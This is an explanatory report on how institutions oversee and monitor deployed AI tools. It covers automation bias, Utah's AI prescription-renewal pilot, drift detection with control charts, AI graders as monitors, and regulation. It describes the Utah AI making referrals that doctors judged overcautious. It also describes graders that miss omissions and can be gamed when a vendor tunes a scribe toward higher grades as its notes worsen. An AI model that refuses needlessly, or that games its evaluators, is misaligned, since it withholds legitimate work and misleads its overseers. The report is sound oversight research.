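The evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who gave Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, either an algorithm's prediction or the same prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the study took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

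These results cast doubt on the idea that officials trust algorithms more than human experts. But they offer an agency little reassurance, because officials who trust an algorithm only as much as they trust an expert may still accept its mistakes.

People seem to resist bad advice better when they know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. So laboratory results probably overstate the problem for specialists who have enough time. But the mammogram readers were specialists, and they still accepted many wrong ratings.

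### When people and tools do better together

A person can improve on a tool if the two make different mistakes, or if the person has information that the tool lacks. In the study cited by Mansuri and colleagues, AI help made radiologists better at finding incidental lung clots because the software flagged clots they would have missed. The radiologists could check each flag against the scan. A caseworker who knows that an applicant has just moved can correct a tool that has only the old address.

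Combining human and AI judgment can also leave a good tool underused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. In the formula's terms, the doctors' f was too high, meaning they often did not use the better answers available to them.

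The cases came with all the relevant facts written down, which favors the model because information about real patients is less complete and orderly. Much stronger models have since replaced the one in the trial, so the risk of a doctor overriding a better answer has probably grown. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which AI help did modestly improve doctors' work, and suggests that training in AI or a more collaborative way of working may increase the benefit.

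### What makes errors hard to catch

Rare errors are hard to catch because reviewers stop expecting them. If 1% of notes contain a serious error and a doctor signs 20 notes a day, the doctor will sign a note with a serious error about every five working days. The doctor finds nothing seriously wrong in the 99 notes in between and comes to see checking as a waste of time. A more accurate tool can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the institution then gains less from the tool than it expected.

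The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work or when they had a favorable attitude toward AI.

Time pressure makes this worse, and it often arises because the tool was adopted to save time. AI summaries saved Home Office caseworkers time on asylum interviews, but checking each summary against the full transcript would use up much of that saving. Reviewers who can't see the source at all, such as a doctor whose AI scribe has deleted the recording, can judge only whether the text is plausible, and language models are very good at writing plausible text. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as a reasonable worry that fluent writing increases automation bias, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

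According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, asking an AI to explain its recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

### How to improve review, and measure it

An institution can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to follow wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so at a rate of 3.9%. Both rates are far lower than the radiologists', but the tasks were too different to attribute the difference to the order alone. A full first reading takes up most of the time that the tool was supposed to save, so a hospital could reserve it for high-risk cases or a random sample.

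*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends limiting reviewers' workload and requiring them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the tool. If only disagreement required a reason, accepting an output would always be the quickest option.

An institution can measure d directly by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It removes the rest before anyone acts on them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, d is about 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 80%. The planted errors need to resemble the tool's real ones, including omissions, because an absurd dose is easier to spot than a missing diagnosis. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when, which may also keep them alert.

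Auditing accepted outputs avoids the problem of inventing realistic errors. Suppose reviewers correct 40 of 1,000 notes and accept the other 960. A second expert checks 200 of the accepted notes against the recordings and finds errors in six. At that rate, about 29 of the 960 accepted notes would contain errors, so the reviewers would have caught 40 of about 69 faulty notes, or 58%. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organization ECRI, argues for such audits in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He says a hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but a brief glance doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors.

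Another option is to send reviewers only the uncertain cases. Qiu and colleagues had their diagnostic agent rate whether it had collected enough evidence in each of 551 cases of common acute illness. The half with the strongest evidence contained three wrong diagnoses, and the other half contained 85. If doctors caught 60% of the errors in the cases they reviewed, reviewing every case would leave about 35 errors. Reviewing only the uncertain half would halve the work and leave about 37. If the lighter workload raised their catch rate to 70%, about 29 would remain.

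Those catch rates are invented, because the study tested how well the agent sorted cases, not how well doctors reviewed them. The sorting also failed on cases drawn from many specialties. An institution that adopts this approach still needs to audit some of the tool's high-confidence cases, since errors in them would otherwise reach patients unseen.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can reduce human review as evidence builds up. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched an AI system there that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state had waived some licensing rules to allow this. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, and it must refer complicated cases to a doctor.

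The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

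The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. This is an improvement because under the original rule, a group that included blood thinners could have advanced after only a few reviewed cases.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports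 of serious safety incidents.

The 91% figure is how often doctors agreed with the AI, so we can't tell from it how often the AI was wrong. Doctors would query 9% of renewals if 9% were unsafe and they caught every one, if 30% were unsafe and they caught three in ten, or if none were unsafe and they were being careful. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

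A second doctor reviewed the cases that the first had queried, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases. This second review could only raise the approval rate from the initial 91%, because the second doctor did not recheck renewals that the first had approved. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation makes a more useful comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring if the doctors judged the cases independently, but if they had already seen the AI's recommendation, it could have influenced them all.

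Utah could settle much of this by having outside doctors judge a sample of approved renewals without seeing the AI's answer, and by planting test cases with a dangerous drug interaction. Even if doctors found no serious errors in a drug group's 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 2.4% if they caught only half of the errors. The light checks in phase three would be slow to reveal a problem. With 1,000 renewals a month and a 10% sample, a fault affecting one renewal in 200 would have only a 39% chance of appearing in a given month's sample.

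The published agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum for Doctronic to meet. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but it would change the system, so the earlier reviews would no longer be good evidence about it.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's suspension in April 2026, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every renewal. Review before a prescription is issued is safer than no review, but the state had not published the share of errors that the doctors caught.

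Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The state deserves credit for this caution, since the company had expected to automate sooner. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. That same month, Utah approved three more health AI trials that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

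### Does oversight only shift the blame?

Ben Green, a US researcher on algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them. The rules still make a flawed tool look safe enough to use. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output, even though they chose the tool and the official may have had two minutes to check it.

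Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. The experiments on wrong advice support his main point, since requiring human review does not determine how many errors the reviewer catches. Utah's arrangements also show how people can be made responsible for decisions they do not control. A licensed doctor's name goes on every AI prescription renewal, including those in later phases that no doctor will have read before the pharmacy fills them. The state does require the companies to carry insurance or insure themselves, and patients can still sue.

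The reply to Green is that bad review is a reason to improve review. Even the least experienced radiologists corrected a fifth of the wrong ratings, all of which would have stood without a reviewer. A reviewer can also consider facts that the tool never received, as a misconduct panel does when a student brings in early drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a matter of organizational design, in which the reviewer has to understand the system and be able to influence what it does. On this view, an agency should fix reviewers' workload and access to sources before it gives up on human review.

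This reply works only for institutions that do those things, and requiring evidence in advance, as Green demands, is a good way to find out which ones do. Measuring d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, would also make blame easier to assign. If an agency knows its reviewers catch 30% of errors and keeps using the tool anyway, it can't fairly blame a reviewer for missing one of the other 70%.

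## How can an institution tell that performance has fallen?

An institution can tell that a tool's performance has fallen by regularly checking a random sample of its current output against correct answers and comparing the error rate with the one measured before launch. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance and must include cases the tool did not flag. Faster signals, such as a change in the mix of patients or a run of complaints, help staff decide where to look but do not measure errors.

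### Four sources of drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because its inputs, its setting or the tool itself has changed. The first sign of drift depends on which of these has changed.

| What changes | Example | First sign | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A hospital buys a new scanner | Input statistics shift, or more jobs fail | Hours to days |
| The link between inputs and right answers | Students switch to a new AI model whose prose a detector has not learned | Audits find more errors | Weeks, or however long the right answers take to arrive |
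| The tool | The vendor updates the model | Answers change on a fixed set of old cases | The same day, if staff rerun the set after each update |
| The way staff use it | Nurses start dismissing alerts unread | Staff override, edit or open the output more or less often | Days to weeks, with several possible explanations |

The kidney model in Toronto that flagged every patient is an example of changed inputs. A daily count of image file types would have revealed the switch from JPEGs to PNGs at once. A change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers is the hardest kind to notice, because the data look normal and the software is the same.

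Model updates can have large effects. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In all five pairs, the newer version graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A university that tracked its students' average could have concluded that their writing had become much worse when only the grader had changed. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. The study could not determine whether the models or the software that served them caused the shifts, but students' grades would be affected the same way in either case.

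Changes in staff behavior are easy to detect but hard to interpret. If doctors start correcting fewer of an AI scribe's notes, the notes may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The hospital can plant known errors in some notes to see whether doctors are still reading them.

### Why input statistics are not enough

Many monitoring products compare this month's inputs with last year's, because this needs no right answers. The overall error rate, however, depends on two things for each type of case:

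Error rate = sum over all types of (share of cases of that type × error rate on that type)

Input statistics cover only the shares. Suppose a tool is wrong on 2% of routine cases and 20% of complex ones:

| | Complex cases | Errors on routine cases | Overall error rate | Do the inputs look different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 2% | 3.8% | |
| Fewer complex cases | 5% | 2% | 2.9% | Yes |
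| Tool gets worse at routine cases | 10% | 6% | 7.4% | No |

An institution that monitored only a tool's inputs could investigate a change that had improved performance and miss a near doubling of the error rate. Large institutions also get too many input alarms. In a health system with 100,000 visits a month, a four-month change in patients' average age would be statistically significant but almost certainly harmless. Input statistics are still worth collecting because they can reveal problems such as a missing laboratory feed, which can ruin a tool's output long before an audit finds the errors.

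### A control chart for errors

A control chart plots the error rate from each audit against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. Suppose an AI scribe made serious errors in 5% of its notes during a pilot, and a group of clinics now audits 100 random notes a week. Even if nothing changes, most weeks will have between two and eight faulty notes. The usual limit is three standard deviations (three sigma) above the baseline rate p₀, for an audit of n cases:

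Limit = p₀ + 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = 0.05 + 3√(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 11.5%

Twelve or more faulty notes in a week therefore set off an investigation. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the chance of finding 12 or more in a given week is about 30%, so the alarm takes 3.4 weeks on average and has about a one in six chance of taking more than five. If the error rate stays at 5%, a false alarm occurs about once every 234 weeks, or four and a half years.

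With 20 notes a week, the limit rises to 19.6%, so four faulty notes set off the alarm. If the error rate doubles, the alarm has only a 13% chance of going off each week, and the average wait is 7.5 weeks. False alarms come about once in 63 weeks, almost four times as often as with 100 notes. But at ten minutes a note, checking 20 notes takes just over three hours a week, while checking 100 takes about 17.

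The limit is reliable only if the baseline is accurate. If the pilot happened to measure 4% when the true rate was 5%, the limit would be 9.9%, and ten faulty notes would set off an alarm. False alarms would then occur about once every 35 weeks.

The auditors should grade the scribe's draft as well as the note the doctor signs. If doctors correct 60% of the errors, a rise in the drafts' error rate from 5% to 10% appears in the signed notes as a rise from 2% to 4%, which takes longer to detect. The gap between the two rates also shows whether the doctors are still catching errors.

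An institution that checks results more often than the chart allows for risks false alarms. When nothing has changed, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A common practice in AI monitoring is to repeat such a test on recent results every time a new one arrives. Li (2026) simulated this practice in *Who Drifted*, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

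An institution can check Li's alternative after every case. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new result that performance has changed. If performance has not changed, the bets are fair at best, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the gambler reaches $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however many cases it checks.

### Cumulative-sum charts

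A control chart of this kind treats each week separately, so it is slow to detect small changes. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess errors from week to week. In the scribe example, the clinics could add the number of faulty notes each week, subtract 6, and reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero:

New total = max(0, old total + faulty notes − 6)

The 6 subtracted from each week's count is halfway between the 5 faulty notes expected at baseline and the 7 expected at an error rate of 7%. An alarm goes off when the running total reaches 10. Suppose the counts for seven weeks are 7, 8, 6, 9, 8, 7 and 8. No week comes near 12, but the running total goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 8, 9, 11 and sets off the alarm in the seventh week.

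| True error rate | Weekly limit, 20 notes | Weekly limit, 100 notes | CUSUM, 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | False alarm every 63 weeks | Every 234 weeks | Every 250 weeks or so |
| 7% | Alarm after 21 weeks on average | 21 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| 10% | 7.5 weeks | 3.4 weeks | About 3 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects the smaller change in half the time, using the same audits and without adding false alarms. It has little advantage for detecting a sudden, large failure, so an institution can run both charts on the same numbers.

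Hospitals already use a version of this method to monitor surgeons, adjusting the expected number of deaths for how sick the patients were so that a surgeon does not set off the alarm merely by taking harder cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI grader.

### Late outcomes, flagged cases and small groups

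These charts depend on someone knowing the right answer within the week. Officials had to wait a year to learn whether the model that predicted homelessness was right. A university that uses an AI writing detector may never find out who wrote an essay. In work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues drew on experts and studies to identify barriers to monitoring, including right answers that are missing, late or costly to obtain.

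An institution can detect a fall in performance sooner by having experts judge recent cases from the evidence available now, then checking their judgments against the outcomes when those arrive. It should also group results by the date of the prediction and mark recent months as incomplete. A biopsy may reveal a false cancer alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, so the latest months will always seem to have few missed cancers.

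Auditing only flagged cases takes little work but leaves out the misses. If the sepsis alert at Mass General Brigham missed 10 cases per 1,000 encounters instead of 5, the share of its flags that were correct would fall only from 11.4% to 9.2%, a drop that auditors looking at flagged patients could easily attribute to chance. A random audit of unflagged patients would help, but only about 1 in 150 of them had sepsis. It is more efficient to start from every patient whom doctors later treated for sepsis and check whether the tool had flagged them, with a smaller random audit to look for sepsis that both the tool and the doctors missed.

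Voluntary feedback has a similar bias. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports produced by the AI imaging platform over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of the 638 ratings were positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the AI had missed something clinically relevant. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the approval rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. The complaints can still help identify the kinds of error to look for.

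An overall error rate can also hide a failure confined to one group. Suppose a scribe's error rate for patients who speak through an interpreter jumps from 5% to 30%, and these patients account for a tenth of visits. The overall rate rises only to 7.5%, and the weekly chart of 100 notes would take about 14 weeks to signal. A separate weekly audit of 20 interpreted visits would have an 89% chance of signaling in the first week. In a simulation by Li, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, but a monitor that tracked topics separately did.

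More charts produce more false alarms. With ten groups and 20 audited cases in each, at least one chart would give a false alarm in about 15% of weeks. The institution can compensate by raising the limits, or respond to a first alarm by auditing more cases from that group.

### When an alert prevents what it predicts

A useful alert can look worse than it is because staff act on it. Suppose 300 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will suffer organ failure from sepsis unless someone treats them early. The alert flags 240 of them and 1,900 other patients, and early treatment prevents organ failure in half of the 240.

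| | Organ failures prevented | Organ failures recorded | Of these, flagged | Measured sensitivity | Share of flags followed by organ failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 0 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 11.2% |
| Staff act on every alert | 120 | 180 | 120 | 67% | 5.6% |
| Staff act on half the alerts | 60 | 240 | 180 | 75% | 8.4% |

The software finds patients equally well in all three rows. Its measured sensitivity falls when staff start using it, because patients who avoid organ failure thanks to an alert no longer count as cases. When staff tire of the alerts and ignore half of them, 60 more patients suffer organ failure, but measured sensitivity rises from 67% to 75%, so a hospital that monitored only sensitivity would think performance had improved.

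The opposite bias can also occur, for example when an alert prompts the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a Sepsis-3 case.

In this example, the total number of organ failures moves in the right direction, although in a real hospital it would also depend on how sick the patients were. Reviewers can also judge whether a sample of flagged patients had signs of sepsis at the time of the alert, whatever happened later. Withholding alerts from a few randomly chosen patients would give the clearest evidence, but is hard to justify once a hospital believes the alert saves lives. Comparing outcomes before and after an unplanned outage is less reliable but puts nobody at extra risk.

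Retraining can make the problem worse. In the records from the second row, many patients who look septic turn out fine, so a model trained on those records would give similar patients lower scores.

### AI graders as monitors

People cannot read everything that generative tools write. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. So vendors and hospitals also use AI graders, or AI judges, to monitor these tools after launch.

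These graders detect some kinds of error poorly. In a study cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, graders of eight designs detected added or altered facts well, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Checking each fact in the transcript against the note partly solved this. In an evaluation of a pediatric tool, graders that gave only a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

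A grader can also distort the tool it monitors. Suppose a vendor tries 50 versions of a scribe's instructions and keeps the one with the highest grade. If the grader doesn't detect missing follow-up advice, the chosen version may leave out more of it, and the grades will rise as the notes get worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the grader has then become part of the treatment it was meant to measure. They recommend that clinicians who don't know the grades compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used to choose it. Nobody has tested their proposed requirements as a package, and 19 of the paper's 66 references are preprints. But the graders' weakness with omissions justifies the basic precaution of having clinicians review a random sample of notes that passed, which would cost little.

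### Has the grader changed, or the tool?

The grader in the earlier example reported an error rate of 12.5% when the true rate was 10%. If an update to the grader doubled the share of good notes it wrongly faulted, from 5% to 10%, the reported rate would rise to 17% even though the scribe had not changed.

Such updates happen without the hospital changing anything, and they can have large effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing one version of a Mistral grader with the next changed 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), successive releases of one family of models did not become reliably more accurate at grading.

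The solution is to keep a set of old recordings, the notes that the scribe wrote from them, and clinicians' grades for those notes. When the grades on new notes fall, staff can run two checks:

| Regrade the old notes | Rerun the scribe on the old recordings | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grades change | Wait until the grader is fixed | The grader changed, and the scribe may have too |
| Grades stay the same | New notes are worse | The scribe changed |
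| Grades stay the same | New notes are as good as before | The visits, the recordings or the way staff use the scribe changed |

The first check works because the old notes don't change, so any change in their grades must come from the grader. Li turned this check into a continuous test by mixing old, human-graded texts into the stream of new ones. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the test identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the test was right in 110 of 120 runs on one set of texts and all 240 on another. The old texts have to appear often enough for the test to detect a changed grader before the main monitor raises a false alarm about the tool.

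These experiments used general text rather than medical notes. Also, however often a hospital repeats a test on a fixed set, it learns only whether the grader treats old cases as it used to. If the hospital opens a children's clinic, for example, it will have notes unlike any in the set, so clinicians need to keep grading some fresh cases too.

### How many institutions monitor their tools?

Nobody seems to have good figures on how often clinicians formally oversee AI tools after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a news item, describes a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies without naming the review or its authors. None of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. The news item concludes that oversight "vanishes" at launch,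 which goes further than the finding, because a hospital may monitor a tool without publishing how. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments, up to 22% of all deployments could have formal oversight.

Other reviews support the more modest conclusion that little has been published about monitoring in practice. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline, which gave little advice on measures or statistics. Two other reviews, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, found limited evidence from tools in routine care. These reviews count publications, so they can't show how many hospitals monitor their tools.

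A March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues helps explain why monitoring is difficult. It draws on three workshops with government, academic and industry experts and a review of 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Human interaction came up proportionately more in the workshops than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest that it is underexplored.

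Participants described basic gaps, including a lack of trusted standards, agreed baselines and thresholds for action. They did not know how often to monitor a model or how to detect that it had become outdated. Deployers often could not examine how vendors' products worked, and companies had little incentive to share bad results. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The report records these problems without ranking or solving them, and it concentrates on generative AI. The statistical part of the problem is easier than these gaps make it seem, because control charts are a simple, old method. An institution can set its own baseline and threshold today and decide in advance who may act on a problem.

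### A suspension plan

A suspension plan sets out what will happen when a chart signals, so nobody has to argue about it while patients are at risk. This one is for the scribe in the control chart example. The clinics have decided to tolerate serious errors in at most 8% of notes.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Routine check | Each week, doctors compare 100 random draft notes with their recordings |
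| Warning limit | 10 or 11 faulty notes in a week, or a CUSUM total of 10 |
| Response to a warning | Audit 200 more notes within three working days, check for updates and rerun the old recordings |
| Stop limit | 12 or more faulty notes in a week, 20 or more in the extra 200, or one error that seriously harms a patient |
| Who may switch it off | The scribe's named owner or deputy and, out of hours, the senior doctor on duty, without asking the vendor or management |
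| What staff do meanwhile | Doctors write their own notes and see fewer patients per session; a team rechecks notes written since the last normal audit, medications first |
| Evidence for a restart | A known cause, a repair, and at most 30 faulty notes in a silent trial of 500 new visits |
| Who approves the restart | A clinical safety committee that does not include the scribe's owner |

The warning limit is two standard deviations above the baseline. If the scribe's error rate had not changed, the weekly count would still reach this limit of 10 faulty notes about once in 35 weeks, which is often enough to keep staff in practice. If the error rate doubled, 55% of weeks would reach it. The clinics judge the extra 200 notes separately, because a week chosen for its high count will overstate the error rate. Twelve faulty notes out of 100 do not quite prove that the true rate is above 8%, but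 a pause of a few days does less harm than waiting for proof.

*Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post Launch Control* recommends that each tool have a named owner and that clinicians know who receives their concerns. Without an owner, a warning can pass between the IT department, the clinical lead and the vendor while the tool keeps running. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) examines cases including the Epic Sepsis Model and argues that responsibility for monitoring and correcting medical AI is often unclear. The plan gives the restart decision to someone other than the owner because the owner may also be the person who championed the scribe.

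Switching a tool off can be unsafe. If a hospital suspends a sepsis alert, nurses must return to screening patients by hand, which some may never have done. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend checking the fallback before launch for any AI that blocks unsafe output or sends urgent cases to a doctor. A university can suspend a writing detector more easily, by opening no new cases based on its scores and pausing existing cases that depend on them.

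If the contract requires the vendor to keep an earlier version of the model, going back to it can be quicker than a full suspension. The Montreal platform first returns a model that breaches its limits to silent testing, then goes back to the earlier version if the problem remains. An earlier version won't help if performance fell because of a new kind of patient or a change in how staff work.

The restart test is stricter than a normal week's audit because the scribe has already failed once. Thirty faulty notes out of 500 is a 6% error rate, with a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of just under 8%. A scribe whose true error rate was back at 5% would pass about 87% of the time. With 300 notes, the clinics could allow only 16 faulty ones, and the same scribe would pass about two times in three. If the vendor can't find the cause, a good result on 500 notes is weaker evidence, because the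 same fault could recur the following week.

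## What do laws and regulators require?

Few laws limit how often an AI tool may be wrong. US federal agencies must test and monitor their riskiest tools, and the European Union will require institutions to monitor theirs, but neither requirement includes a maximum error rate. US medical laboratories, by contrast, have worked under numerical error limits for decades.

| Rules | Must the deployer test? | Must it monitor? | Is an error rate named? | When must use stop? |
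|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Yes | No | When the tool does not meet the required practices or its risks can't be controlled |
| US medical device rules | No, the vendor must | Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries | Only in some vendors' own plans | No general rule for hospitals |
| Joint Commission guidance | Recommended | Recommended | No | The hospital decides |
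| US rules on health-record software | No | No | No, but vendors disclose test results | No rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No, the vendor must | Yes | No, but vendors declare their accuracy | When the deployer has reason to think the tool poses a risk |
| US laboratory rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many tests | When control samples fail |
| US bank guidance | Expected | Expected | No | The bank decides |

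### US federal agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its main rules on agencies' own use of AI in April 2025, in memo M-25-21. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must:

1. test the tool before using it and plan how to reduce its risks
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs
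3. monitor the tool for poor performance and harmful effects
4. train and assess the staff who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

An agency that can't see a vendor's code, model or data still has to test the tool. It can query the tool itself or send the vendor test cases to run. Querying the tool itself is safer because a vendor that runs the test could submit the best of several attempts, as Ontario's AI scribe vendors could have done.

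Agencies must safely discontinue a high-impact tool that does not meet the seven practices. They must also have a plan to discontinue one that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but OMB does not define that level or tell agencies to define it. An agency could therefore keep a benefits tool that wrongly rejected one claimant in ten, if it considered that rate appropriate and had followed the seven practices. It would have to discontinue a much more accurate tool that had no impact assessment.

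The impact assessment would be a good place to write down an error limit. It already has to compare the tool's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, and a named person has to sign it.

Pilot programs are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the practices where they can. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool if following the practice would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

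### Which tools count as high-impact?

An agency can avoid all seven practices by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and detecting benefit fraud. An agency can overcome this presumption by explaining in writing why the tool's output is not a principal basis for a decision.

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and rated 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They decided that another 110 uses presumed high-impact were not, roughly one for every four they rated high-impact. The proportion was much higher at the Department of Homeland Security, where MeriTalk counted 51 active high-impact uses and 46 presumed high-impact uses that the department decided were not. The Department of Health and Human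 Services rated only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because most systems combine software with a human process. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, but it could also cover a search tool a caseworker uses to find a form. Agencies would therefore need lighter rules for minor uses.

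In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. It argued that an AI's output is not usually a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the hiring example. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he said an AI's summary and recommendation would logically strongly influence who gets the job.

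OPM's argument depends on how good the human review is. Under M-25-21, a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and OPM accepts that oversight alone does not exempt a tool. Reviewers can look at all the evidence and still follow the machine, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often did. An agency that relies on OPM's argument should therefore measure how many errors its officials catch. However, M-25-21 no longer requires an agency to test or monitor a tool once the agency has decided that the tool is not high-impact.

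### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to follow the seven practices or stop using their high-impact tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they did:

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
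| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or stopped any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for two others |
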